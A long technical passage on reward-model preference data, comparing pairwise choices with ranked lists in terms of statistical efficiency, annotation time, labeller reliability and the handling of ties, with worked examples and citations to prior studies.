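Zhu and colleagues also ran a simulation with rankings of four and nine responses. They drew the weights and the response features at random from a three-dimensional normal distribution, and varied the number of samples from 10 to 500. Both methods converged, but the full fit had the smaller error, and the gap was wider for rankings of nine. The table above shows the same pattern, with splitting making the standard error 3% larger for rankings of four and 7% larger for rankings of nine. The sizes of the gaps may differ, because the table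 assumes evenly matched responses and the simulation drew them at random. The simulation was also much simpler than real training, since it had only three weights to estimate and its rankings followed Plackett-Luce exactly, while a reward model can have billions of parameters.

Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, criticise earlier guarantees, including those of Zhu and colleagues, for failing to improve with longer rankings. Their own guarantee does improve. It applies to online learning, where an algorithm chooses which responses the labeller ranks next, and theirs picks the set whose scores are most uncertain on average. If every set contains K responses, then after T rounds the learned behaviour falls short of the best possible reward by at most about

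$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{TK}}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee better than about $d/(K\sqrt{T})$. When rankings grow from four responses to nine, the upper bound falls by 33% and the lower bound by 56%. The effective numbers for the full fit imply that the standard error falls by 44%, which lies between the two. For long lists the effective number grows roughly in proportion to K, so the standard error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, as in the upper bound.

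Lee and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first result of this kind for preference-based reinforcement learning. A similar gain was already known for the simpler problem of finding a near-best item in a fixed collection. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, showed that having people rank their top m items instead of naming only the best reduces the number of questions needed by a factor of about m.

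For annotation efficiency, though, the product TK in the upper bound matters more than K alone, because TK is the total number of responses shown to labellers. The bound therefore establishes a gain per ranking, but not per response read. The previous section's formula does give a gain per response, but that gain is a constant factor, which such bounds omit.

In an older result, Hajek and colleagues proved that the full fit, the split fit, and a method that keeps only pairs with no response in common are all optimal up to a logarithmic factor when items are assigned to users at random. Methods that share this guarantee can still differ by a large constant factor. For a ranking of nine evenly matched responses, the three methods are worth 12.3, 10.8 and 4 comparisons respectively, a difference that matters a great deal to a developer paying annotators by the hour.

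### Rankings of different lengths

InstructGPT's rankings varied in length, so Ouyang and colleagues also had to decide how much weight to give each one. If every derived pair has the same weight, a ranking of nine responses counts six times as much as a ranking of four. They averaged the loss over the pairs from each prompt, which makes both rankings count the same.

The most precise choice lies between these. When combining gradients of different reliability, a developer should weight each one in proportion to its curvature H divided by its variance J. For K evenly matched responses, this ratio is 3/(K+1), so each derived pair should get a weight proportional to 1/(K+1). A ranking of nine responses, with 36 pairs, then has a total weight of 36/10 = 3.6, three times the 6/5 = 1.2 for a ranking of four, which has 6 pairs.

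The table shows the combined value of one ranking of four and one of nine under different weights. The weight 1/(K−1) comes from the way Hajek and colleagues link items in their analysis.

| Weight per derived pair | Weight of a nine-way ranking relative to a four-way one | Effective number from both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all pairs | 6 | 13.6 |
| Proportional to 1/(K+1) | 3 | 14.4 |
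| Proportional to 1/(K−1) | 2.25 | 14.1 |
| Equal total for each prompt | 1 | 10.8 |
| Full Plackett-Luce fit | – | 16.2 |

Giving each prompt equal weight is the worst choice here. The two rankings together are worth 10.8 comparisons, exactly as much as the ranking of nine alone, so the work on the ranking of four is wasted. Equal weight per pair loses only about 6% compared with the best weights. The calculation gives the same weights for the linear reward model of Zhu and colleagues if the features of different responses vary independently and the scores are close together.

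Han and Xu's results also provide a check on equal weighting. In a simulation with equal numbers of rankings of three, four, five and six items, the standard deviation was 0.131 for the split fit and 0.124 for the full fit. The split fit's relative precision was therefore 90%, which matches the calculation for equal weight per pair. Weights of 1/(K+1) would have raised the relative precision to about 92%, a small gain because the rankings were similar in length. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) also found in simulations that optimal weights matter most when the rankings differ greatly in size.

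The calculation leaves out prompt clustering. Clustering makes a long ranking add less information than its effective number suggests, and it moves the best weights closer to equal totals for each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues' averaging may therefore be more sensible than it looks in the table.

### When splitting is the safer choice

Fitting the full ranking is more precise than fitting the pairs only if labellers rank as Plackett-Luce describes. Fitting the pairs requires only that the model give the right probability for each pair, not for the whole order.

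Near-duplicate responses can bias a fit to full rankings. Suppose A, B and C have equal true scores, but B and C are almost word for word the same, so the labeller always ranks them next to each other. A comes first half the time and last half the time. When the rankings are split into pairs, A wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so the fit correctly gives all three the same score. In the full fit, last place lowers a score by more than first place raises it, so A ends up 0.25 below the other two, and the model predicts that A would beat B 44% of the time instead of 50%. More rankings of the same kind wouldn't remove this error.

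Carelessness near the bottom of the list is another reason to split. The full fit gets most of its extra precision from the lowest places, where a tired labeller may stop concentrating. Suppose labellers rank four nearly equal responses, choosing the top two carefully but putting the last two in random order. Both fits then underestimate the differences in score, the full fit by 26% and the split fit by 17%. Even after correcting for this shrinkage, a ranking is worth 2.5 comparisons when split and 2.1 when fitted whole. With nine responses and the last three in random order, the figures are 9.1 and 8.1.

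A developer who knows where labellers stop choosing carefully can do better by leaving the later choices out of the Plackett-Luce product. Han and Xu show that a fit using only the first few choices also converges. In the example with four responses, keeping just the two careful choices is worth 2.8 comparisons, more than either of the other methods. But developers rarely know where labellers stop being careful, and the point probably varies between labellers and prompts.

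*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ranking whole but changes the Plackett-Luce loss to allow for the possibility that the observed order is wrong, either because annotators are inconsistent or because some responses are nearly tied. The method trains a language model directly on rankings, but the same kinds of error occur in reward model data.

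Splitting doesn't protect against every failure. If labellers rank three responses as in the Pendergrass-Bradley model from the previous section, even the derived pairs don't have Bradley-Terry probabilities, so both fits give the wrong scores. Splitting also doesn't help when preferences form cycles, because the ranking hides the cycles before either method is applied.

When Plackett-Luce holds, a developer who splits rankings into pairs can recover the lost precision by collecting about 7% more rankings of four responses, or 14% more rankings of nine. More data can't remove the bias that comes from fitting full rankings when the model is wrong. Splitting is therefore a reasonable default for the short lists that labellers usually see, as long as the developer doesn't treat the derived pairs as independent.

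## How long ranking takes compared with choosing between two

A ranking of nine evenly matched responses is worth 10.8 pairwise choices if the developer splits it into pairs, but the labeller has to read nine responses instead of two and then put them in order. If ranking takes more than 10.8 times as long as one pairwise choice, pairwise choices are a better use of the labeller's time.

### A cost model

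A labeller spends time on three things: reading the prompt, reading the responses and deciding on an order. If the prompt takes a seconds, each response b seconds and each decision c seconds, a ranking of K responses takes about

$$T(K) = a + bK + c\,\log_2(K!)$$

The last term assumes that the labeller sorts the list by comparing two responses at a time, about as efficiently as possible, and so makes 4.6 decisions for four responses and 18.5 for nine.

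Suppose, for illustration, that the prompt takes 30 seconds to read, each response takes another 30, and each decision takes 10. A pairwise choice then takes 30 + 60 + 10 = 100 seconds. The table compares rankings with pairwise choices that each use a new prompt. The last column uses the effective numbers for split pairs from the previous section.

| Responses shown | Time in seconds | Derived pairs per minute, relative to pairwise choice | Effective comparisons per minute, relative to pairwise choice |
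|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 146 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 196 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 249 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 485 | 7.4 | 2.2 |

In this example, ranking nine responses is 2.2 times as productive as choosing between two, or 2.5 times if the developer fits the whole ranking. Counting derived pairs would overstate the gain as more than sevenfold. If labellers earn 50 cents a minute, an effective comparison costs 83 cents from a pairwise choice, 45 cents from a ranking of four and 37 cents from a ranking of nine.

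Most of the gain comes from the first few extra responses. Ranking five responses doubles the output per minute compared with choosing between two, and ranking nine raises it by only about another 10%. Output peaks at 2.25 times the two-response rate with twelve responses, then slowly falls because sorting time grows faster than the length of the list.

These gains assume that people judge each response as accurately in a long list as in a pair, and that a comparison on a new prompt is worth no more than another on the same prompt. The second assumption favours ranking, because in the 485 seconds it takes to rank nine responses, the labeller could have made almost five pairwise choices, each on a different prompt.

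### Long prompts and long responses

If deciding took no time at all, the gain from a ranking with split pairs would be

$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)} \times \frac{a+2b}{a+bK}$$

The first factor is the effective number of comparisons, and the second is the time for a pairwise choice divided by the time for the ranking. As the list gets longer, their product approaches 3 + 1.5a/b but never reaches it. If the prompt takes as long to read as each response, the limit is 4.5. It rises to 18 if the prompt takes ten times as long as a response, and falls towards 3 as the prompt gets shorter.

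Long prompts favour ranking because the labeller reads the prompt once and uses it for every comparison. Long responses reduce this advantage, since each extra response takes longer to read. Ranking would still have some advantage with no prompt to read. In that case, if decisions also took no time, ranking four responses would give 1.8 times as many effective comparisons per minute as pairwise choices, and ranking nine would give 2.4 times as many.

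Prompt length varies widely between tasks. Among the prompts used for InstructGPT, the median open question was 18 tokens long and the median summarisation prompt 284. (A token is a word or part of a word, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) At four words a second, the question takes about 3 seconds to read and the text to be summarised takes 53. Assume that each answer to the question takes 30 seconds to read and each summary takes 10. At 10 seconds per decision, as before, ranking nine responses gives a gain of 1.7 for the question and 2.7 for the summary. The summary figure is probably too high, because a careful labeller would go back to the text to check each summary.

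The model also casts doubt on an early argument for showing more than two responses. Ziegler and colleagues showed four so that labellers could spread the time spent reading the prompt over more responses, but asked only for the best. In their style tasks, the prompt was an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and each continuation was 24 tokens long, so a typical excerpt took about twice as long to read as a continuation. If deciding took no time, a choice from four would take 1.5 times as long as a choice from two. For evenly matched responses, picking the best of four is also as informative as 1.5 pairwise choices, so showing four would have yielded no more information in the same time.

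Their summarisation tasks suited the format better. When an article is ten times as long as each summary, choosing from four summaries takes only 1.17 times as long as choosing from two, and the gain is 1.3. Ranking all four would have raised the gain to 3.1 if the ordering took no time. Asking only which response is best is wasteful once a labeller has read all four, unless ordering the other three is slow or people do it badly.

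### How labellers decide

Decision time is the least certain part of the model. Ten seconds is plausible for a labeller who remembers both responses, but comparing the second response with the eighth may mean reading both again. If each decision takes 30 seconds, the gain in the worked example falls to 1.5 whether labellers rank four responses or nine, so the five extra responses don't increase output per minute.

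People may also sort inefficiently. A cautious labeller might compare every pair, which takes six decisions for four responses and 36 for nine. At 10 seconds per decision, the gain would be 1.7 for four responses and 1.6 for nine, with a peak of about 1.8 at five or six. Another labeller might form an overall impression of each response while reading and then write down the order almost at once. The formula for decisions that take no time then applies, and with equal reading times the gain for nine responses is 3.2.

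Ranking a list of nine could therefore be 1.5 to 3.2 times as productive as making pairwise choices, depending on how the labeller ranks the responses. That range is too wide for a developer to choose a format from the model alone, though all of these cases fall well short of the sevenfold gain suggested by counting derived pairs.

### How long people take over one judgement

An early and widely used figure of about a minute per pair is an estimate made to set pay, not a logged time. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues hired 16 crowdworkers to compare responses to everyday instructions. They paid 25 cents a pair, aiming for $15 an hour and estimating that a comparison would usually take no more than a minute.

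The responses were also short, averaging 278 characters, or roughly 50 words. After reinforcement learning on the human preferences, the model's average rose to 683 characters at one stage of training, and a minute would have been tighter for those later responses. Longer answers increase b, the part of the annotation time that ranking can't spread over several responses.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports a similar figure from a more recent log. Its 21 evaluators each judged 100 items from a helpfulness dataset and 100 from a harmlessness dataset. A judgement took 56 to 57 seconds on average, with medians of 47 and 48 seconds. These times exclude idle pauses longer than 30 seconds, to leave out breaks. Evaluators may have been reading silently during some of those pauses, so the true working time may have been longer.

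Harder material takes much longer. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, measured an average of 419 seconds, almost seven minutes, for a plain choice between two responses. Their four annotators had to read a source document, a deliberately difficult question about it and two long answers. The documents were Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. The average leaves out unusually long or short times to reduce the effect of breaks.

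The gain from ranking depends on how annotators divide their time between the prompt and the responses, so the total time for a pairwise choice isn't enough to estimate it. If the document and question took half of the 419 seconds, with 100 seconds for each answer and 10 for the decision, ranking nine answers would give a gain of 3.5. If the annotators skimmed the document in a few seconds and spent 200 seconds on each answer, the gain would be only 2.3. None of these three projects reports how the time was divided.

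### Counting pairs in the span-feedback study

CH-Wang and colleagues timed a plain choice to compare it with a fuller protocol, in which annotators also highlighted passages (spans) they liked or disliked in both answers and ticked boxes to explain why. The fuller protocol took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than the plain choice. From these times, they calculate that their protocol is more than nine times as fast per pair.

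The time per pair depends on counting a language model's rewrites as pairs. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked spans in each answer. The model then rewrote the answer, fixing one span at a time, and each fix produced a training pair in which the new version counted as better than the old one. Two answers gave an average of 9.4 such pairs, and the annotator's own choice brought the total to 10.4. Dividing 455 seconds by 10.4 gives 44 seconds per pair, compared with 419 seconds for the plain choice.

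A person compared the responses in only one of the 10.4 pairs. The other 9.4 weren't derived from a ranking either, because the annotator never saw the rewritten versions. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an edit might not improve the answer, since a half-revised text can be inconsistent in style or aims. In the stepwise method, they also didn't train on the annotator's own choice, so they used 9.4 pairs and the speed-up per training pair was 8.7.

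Their training experiment is a better measure of how useful the extra pairs were. They trained language models directly on different kinds of pairs and had four people compare the models' answers. The scores below are Elo ratings, which summarise how often each model's answers won.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 |
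| Original answer against the fully rewritten one | 277 | 1612 |
| Single steps of rewriting, a sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Single steps of rewriting, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

Using all the steps instead of a sample produced 4.7 times as many pairs but raised the rating by only 14 points, well within the margin of error. The difference between plain choices and rewrites was much larger, even with the same number of pairs. The number of pairs seems to have mattered far less than what the annotators' feedback allowed the language model to write.

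In a footnote, CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs and cite instead the improvement in rating from 1612 to 1634 for 9% more annotation time. But the model rated 1612 was trained on full rewrites, which also required the span annotations. The 9% applies to the comparison with plain choices, where the rating rises from 1465 to 1634. That is a large gain for little extra work, but it is uncertain, since the ratings rest on 263 human comparisons and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 4 to 247 points.

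Annotators marked about ten spans across two answers and ticked nearly four boxes for each span, yet this added only 36 seconds. They probably did much of the marking while they read, so the extra questions overlapped with work they had to do anyway. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the plain choice already required careful reading and reasoning.

Evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* gave extra feedback by explaining their reasoning aloud after making their judgements. This took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes per item, about five times as long as the judgement itself. Ranking probably adds little time if labellers can place each response as they read it, and considerably more if they have to return to the responses afterwards.

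### Timings of ranking against choosing

Researchers often claim that ranking takes little more effort than choosing between two responses, but they less often time it. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes ranking as more informative than pairwise comparison and "similarly easy for collection", without giving times. Although ranking can still be efficient, in the worked example ranking four responses takes about twice as long as a pairwise choice, and ranking nine takes almost five times as long.

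The closest direct measurement is in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, written in 2022 and posted in October 2026). The paper compares six interfaces, including a single rating scale, a choice between two options that allowed ties, and several ways of rating or ranking a longer list. The study used a between-groups design with 360 online participants, who gave repeated feedback while a program searched for settings they would like. The two tasks were judging summaries of a text and judging colour adjustments to an image.

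Ou and colleagues found that the list interfaces took longer per round than pairs, but they found no difference in time per item. If the time per item is constant, a list of four takes twice as long as a pair. For evenly matched responses, lists of four then provide 1.8 times as many effective comparisons per minute as pairs do, the same gain as in the worked example.

However, the result may not apply to reward model data. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the times were equal. In a repeated search, people may become familiar with the source text, which would hide the time saved by reading a prompt only once. A labeller can also judge the colours of an image at a glance but has to read a long answer. No published study seems to have timed people both ranking four to nine chatbot answers and making pairwise choices between the same answers.

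Evidence from images and robots is more favourable to larger groups, but it is weak evidence about text. In *K-Sort Arena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a website where visitors rank the outputs of several image or video generators at once. They report that the leaderboard settles 16.3 times faster than with the Elo system used for pairwise votes. This figure comes from simulated votes and measures the number of votes needed, not the time spent voting. It also includes the benefit of a better method for choosing which models to compare. They explain the advantage of ranking by counting each vote on K outputs as K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons and assuming that the benefits of these comparisons add up, which overlooks the dependence between them.

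In a test with ten trained participants, Li and colleagues judged the extra effort of comparing four outputs instead of two to be acceptable. The relative difference was smaller for long prompts, as the cost model predicts. But they chose large groups because people can take in several images or videos faster than several texts, which gives developers of text models little reason to copy the format.

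*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an experiment in which ten experts judged the behaviour of simulated robots, spending 21 minutes with a pairwise interface and 21 minutes with one for comparing groups. The group interface produced better robot behaviour in seven of the ten sessions. If the interfaces were equally good, one or the other would win at least seven sessions about a third of the time, so the result could easily be chance. The group interface also suggested which behaviours to compare, and the experts were told to follow its suggestions two-thirds of the time. Any advantage may therefore have come from the suggestions as well as the grouping.

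Two other recent studies compare pairwise choice with rating, not ranking, but they help show which parts of annotation take time. Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, asked seven people to each rate ten paintings and make ten choices between two paintings, and kept the data from five of them. A choice took 10.7 seconds on average and a rating 27.3. With only about 50 judgements of each kind, this shows little more than that these five people chose between paintings faster than they rated them.

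In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants judged captions for images, and pairwise choices were not significantly faster than ratings. A rating took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading the caption, and a comparison required roughly twice as much reading. The paper suggests that choosing saves more time on complicated tasks such as judging art. But reading could explain the difference between captions and art just as well, since looking at a second painting takes little time.

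A developer could measure these times directly by showing labellers lists of two, four and nine responses to similar prompts and logging how long each list takes. At least three list lengths are needed to estimate a, b and c separately. The labellers would need some practice first, so that the logged times don't mostly reflect learning the interface.

### When labellers rate before they rank

InstructGPT, the best-known example of long rankings, is a poor test of their speed because its labellers did much more than rank. For each output, they first gave an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output followed the instruction, made things up or contained violent content. A labeller with nine outputs could therefore make 108 judgements before ranking them.

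Suppose these judgements took a minute per output, on top of the reading and deciding times in the worked example. The labeller would then spend 1,025 seconds on the task with nine outputs, including 840 seconds before starting to put them in order. In the model, the ratings count as extra reading time. If the developer collected the same ratings in both formats, the gain over pairwise choice would be almost unchanged, at 2.3 for nine outputs. If pairwise labellers could skip the ratings, they would need only 100 seconds per choice and produce almost as many effective comparisons per minute as labellers who rate and rank (0.60 against 0.63).

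It is also unclear how much the ranking step added. If a labeller sticks to their quality scores, any two outputs with different scores are already ordered. With nine outputs on a seven-point scale, as few as two of the 36 pairs might be tied, and the developers could have read the other 34 comparisons off the scores. The ranking could still have been worth collecting, because many outputs probably had the same score and labellers may have changed their minds when they saw all the outputs together. But the interface encouraged ties for outputs of similar quality, and the developers dropped tied pairs from training, so the reward model wasn't trained on some of the closest comparisons.

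## How reliably people rank long lists

The previous section estimated that ranking nine responses is 2.2 times as productive as choosing between two. That estimate assumes that people judge each response as accurately in a list of nine as in a pair, but a labeller could forget the second response by the time they reach the eighth, or stop caring about the order of the bottom half.

### How much extra noise a ranking can afford

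Suppose two responses differ in score by d, but a labeller who ranks them in a long list orders them as if they differed by only sd, where s is a number between 0 and 1. The probability that the better response comes out ahead is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-sd}}$$

When d changes, this probability changes only s times as fast as it would in a pairwise choice. Fisher information depends on the square of that rate, so the information about d is

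$$s^2\,p(1-p)$$

For closely matched responses, p(1−p) stays near 1/4, so the information is multiplied by s². A gain of 2.2 therefore disappears when s² = 1/2.2, or s ≈ 0.67.

The table uses accuracy because it is easier to interpret than s. Suppose labellers pick the better of two typical responses 75% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.10. Using the gains from the previous section's worked example, the table shows how far accuracy can fall in a ranking before pairwise choices become the better use of time.

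| Responses ranked | Gain over pairwise choice with no extra noise | Break-even s | Break-even accuracy of derived pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.81 | 71% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.74 | 69% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 68% |
| 9 | 2.2 | 0.67 | 68% |

A fall in accuracy from 75% to 68% eliminates the whole advantage of ranking nine responses. The choice between five and nine is even more sensitive. Nine responses give only 11% more information per minute than five, so that advantage disappears if s is 5% lower for nine than for five, which corresponds to a fall in accuracy from 75% to 74%. Having four extra responses to read and remember would probably lower accuracy by at least that much.

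The break-even point also depends on how quickly labellers sort. If they place responses almost instantly, the gain for nine responses is 3.2 and s can fall to 0.56. If each decision takes 30 seconds, the gain is 1.5 and s can fall only to 0.82.

### Agreement on pairs and on the best of four

Nobody knows the true scores, so researchers measure how often people agree. For their 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of the tasks to five labellers each. Two of the paper's authors later both answered the same 100 of these repeated tasks. Every task asked for the best of four texts, whereas Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT team reported agreement about which of two responses was better.

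| Task | Who agreed | Agreement | Chance | Share of the distance from chance to full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiest story continuation, best of four (2019) | Two labellers | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| | An author and a labeller | 44% | 25% | 25% |
| | Two authors | 62% | 25% | 49% |
| Reddit summaries, best of four (2019) | Two labellers | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| | An author and a labeller | 38% | 25% | 17% |
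| | Two authors | 61% | 25% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries, two at a time (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) | Labellers or researchers | 72–73% | 50% | 44–46% |
| Instructions (InstructGPT, 2022) | Training labellers | 72.6% | 50% | 45% |

The raw percentages aren't comparable because two people answering at random agree half the time on pairs and a quarter of the time on the best of four. After a correction for chance, the 2019 authors agreed about as well on four texts as people later did on two, which is mildly encouraging for larger groups. The 2019 labellers did far worse, probably mainly for reasons other than the format. They worked for an outside company that had to deliver very quickly, while Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely. The two studies also used different texts, and agreement depends heavily on how much the texts differ in quality.

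These figures also measure agreement only on the best of four. They don't measure agreement on the rest of the ranking, which is the part in doubt.

High agreement can also mean that people share a bad habit. On the Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with each other more often (46%) than with an author (38%), so they seem to have shared a standard that the authors didn't use. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked whether a summary copied whole sentences from the post, as a quick check of accuracy. Long lists could encourage shortcuts like this. If every labeller ranks nine answers from longest to shortest, agreement will be excellent and the reward model will learn to score long answers higher.

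### Agreement with oneself

A retest compares people's answers with their own earlier ones, so differences in taste between people don't affect agreement. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same response as before 68% of the time overall. They did so in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had originally called a response "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". This difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

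Chance agreement in this retest was below 50% because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time. They chose that answer in 148 of 821 judgements in the main dataset. At that rate, a participant answering at random would choose the same side as before about 41% of the time. The 68% agreement therefore reflects somewhat more consistency than it would if chance agreement were 50%.

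This still sets a low limit on repeatability for any format. If people often reverse a choice between two responses within three days, a developer can't expect them to reproduce the order of nine. The retest included no rankings, so it doesn't show whether pairs derived from rankings are less repeatable than pairwise choices. A developer could find out by having labellers rank some lists and make some pairwise choices, then asking them about individual pairs from both a few days later. Reliably distinguishing a repeat rate of 75% from one of 68% would take about 650 repeated comparisons from each format.

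### Long lists contain closer neighbours

Such a test would have to use similar pairs in both formats, because a longer list forces finer distinctions. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve, the average gap between the best two of four responses is 65% of the average gap between two responses drawn at random. The average gap between the fifth and sixth best of nine is 24% of that random-pair average.

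If labellers correctly order two responses an average distance apart 75% of the time, they will correctly order two neighbours in the middle of a list of nine only about 57% of the time. They may feel that they are guessing, and two labellers will often disagree about the order. But they would do just as badly if they compared the same two responses as a separate pair, so low agreement on neighbours doesn't show that ranking has made them careless. The damaging noise comes from labellers misordering responses that they could tell apart in a pair.

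To avoid close comparisons in the middle of a ranking, a developer can ask for only the best and worst responses, a method called best-worst scaling. With four responses, this gives the order of five of the six pairs. If labellers follow the Plackett-Luce model and the responses are evenly matched, the two answers provide as much information as 3.6 pairwise choices, compared with 3.8 for the full ranking. With five responses the figures are 4.7 and 5.4, and with nine they are 8.5 and 12.3. Skipping the middle therefore loses little information for lists of four or five. The method depends heavily on the choice of the worst response, but labellers make that choice directly, whereas in an ordinary ranking the last place goes to whatever remains.

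### Whether lower ranks are noisier

Economists have studied the reliability of rankings since the early 1980s, mostly with surveys in which people rank products or policies. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, trace the best-known finding to Chapman and Staelin (1982). The method breaks each ranking into successive Plackett-Luce choices. The analyst fits the model to the top choices first, then adds the second choices, then the third. If people take equal care throughout, the estimates should become more precise but otherwise stay about the same. Chapman and Staelin, and later Ben-Akiva and colleagues (1992), checked this with a likelihood ratio test, which compares a model with one set of preferences for all ranks to one with a separate set for each rank.

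The estimates often changed significantly as the analysts added lower ranks. They usually shrank towards zero, as if people were less certain about options they liked less, though some grew in the work of Ben-Akiva and colleagues. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, allowed for the shrinkage by giving each rank its own multiplier, which plays the same role as s in the break-even calculation. Many economists concluded that ranking several things is too demanding and that the lower ranks are unreliable.

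Yan and Yoo showed that the same pattern can appear even when people rank without mistakes. They simulated rankers who each had one fixed impression of every option and ordered the options by those impressions. When the errors in the impressions followed the Gumbel distribution, as Plackett-Luce assumes, the test wrongly detected inconsistency about 5% of the time, the intended rate. When the errors followed a normal distribution, it did so in 78% of simulated surveys in which 500 people ranked three options. The average multiplier for the second choice was 0.67, the value at which ranking nine responses loses its advantage. With five options, the multipliers for the second, third and fourth choices were 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63. An analyst who took these at face value would reduce the effective number of comparisons in a full ranking of five evenly matched responses from 5.4 to 3.7, even though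 the rankers had made no mistakes.

Their example with three options, A, B and C from best to worst, shows how this happens. With normally distributed errors, B ranks above C in 73% of all rankings, but in only 70% of those where A comes first. Under Plackett-Luce, these two percentages would be equal, so the second choice looks noisier than the model predicts.

The apparent noise at the lower ranks matters less to a developer who splits rankings into pairs. B ranks above C in 73% of rankings, and B would also win 73% of separate pairwise choices with errors of the same size. The noise comes from looking at the later choices by themselves, as the full Plackett-Luce fit does, which is another reason to split rankings into pairs.

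The surveys could still contain real carelessness. In *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, Nair, Bhat and colleagues tried to separate carelessness from the effect of the usual model's assumptions by fitting real rankings with a model that assumes bell-curve errors (a probit model). In one dataset, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. Under the usual model, the second, fourth and fifth choices were noisier than the first by a fairly lenient statistical standard, but none of these differences was significant under the probit model. In the second dataset, Hong Kong bus operators gave 903 rankings of four hypothetical buses that differed in price, fuel and other features. The lower ranks were significantly noisier under both models, but the effect was much smaller under the probit model.

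Nair and colleagues conclude that ranked data "may be quite reliable after all", which is a little too generous. The estimates for the 91 students also suggested that lower ranks were noisier, and a sample of that size could easily miss a moderate effect. The probit model can also err in the other direction. In their simulations with Gumbel errors, its estimates grew as they added lower ranks, which could hide some real carelessness. The larger dataset suggests that lower ranks are somewhat noisier, but less so than the older studies implied.

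Ranking chatbot answers is also very different from the bus operators' task. The operators compared short lists of features that they could see all at once, while a labeller has to read and remember several paragraphs. Any loss of attention towards the bottom of the list is probably worse with chatbot answers.

### Some people can't rank, or don't

An average multiplier for each rank applies equally to all labellers. A few labellers who rank badly could produce the same average as a slight weakness shared by everyone, but the remedies are different. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, warn that using complete rankings can cause substantial bias when some respondents can't do the task. Their model estimates people's ability to rank along with their preferences. An earlier version, van Dijk, Fok and Paap (2007),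 *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking*, sorts people into hidden groups, each with a different assumed ability. One group might rank the whole list properly, while another can name a favourite but orders the rest at random.

In simulations and one real application, van Dijk and colleagues found that this model was clearly more precise than using only first choices, as long as some people could rank. They also found that it avoided the bias from those who couldn't. So researchers need not discard everyone's lower ranks just because some people rank unreliably.

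A few bad rankers are enough to change which format is better. Suppose derived pairs from careful labellers are 75% accurate, and one labeller in five submits a random order. Overall accuracy falls to 70%, just above the break-even point for lists of four. If three in ten do so, it falls to 67.5%, and even rankings of nine are no better than careful pairwise choices. But people who submit random rankings may also click at random on pairs, so this counts against ranking only if the longer task makes more people give up.

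Developers can catch some of these labellers. Scale AI, the company that recruited labellers for Ziegler and colleagues, mixed in tasks on which several trusted labellers had already agreed and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. Developers can do the same with rankings by planting a clearly bad response in some lists. A labeller who ranks it third out of nine is probably not reading to the end. Rankings need such checks more than pairwise choices do, because a ranking cannot contain the cycles that can reveal carelessness in pairwise choices.

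The planted responses can also reveal fatigue. If a labeller places them correctly in the morning but not in the afternoon, the developer should shorten the shift. If the mistakes occur at all hours but mainly in long lists, the lists are too long.

### Ties and tiers

A labeller who can't tell two responses apart has to choose at random unless the interface allows ties. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) let annotators sort responses into tiers instead of a strict order. The annotators, all experts in generative AI, ranked five edited versions of an image by how well each followed the instruction, how well it preserved the rest of the image, and its overall quality. An annotator could put version 3 first, versions 1 and 2 tied for second, and versions 4 and 5 tied for third. This ranking orders eight of the ten pairs, and Luo and colleagues dropped the two tied pairs.

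The final benchmark contained 1,238 pairs for overall quality, but only 944 for following the instruction and 890 for preserving the image. Annotators probably judged more pairs as ties on the narrower criteria. For example, if two edits both follow an instruction perfectly, neither should rank higher on that criterion.

Allowing ties can make the remaining answers more informative, because the labeller no longer mixes guesses with real preferences. Suppose a labeller declares a tie whenever their impressions of two responses differ by less than half a point on the score scale. Two evenly matched responses then tie about a quarter of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, each comparison of such a pair, counting ties, gives 17% more information about which response is better than a forced choice would. Ties between evenly matched responses don't indicate which one is better, so a developer can drop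 them without losing any of that 17%.

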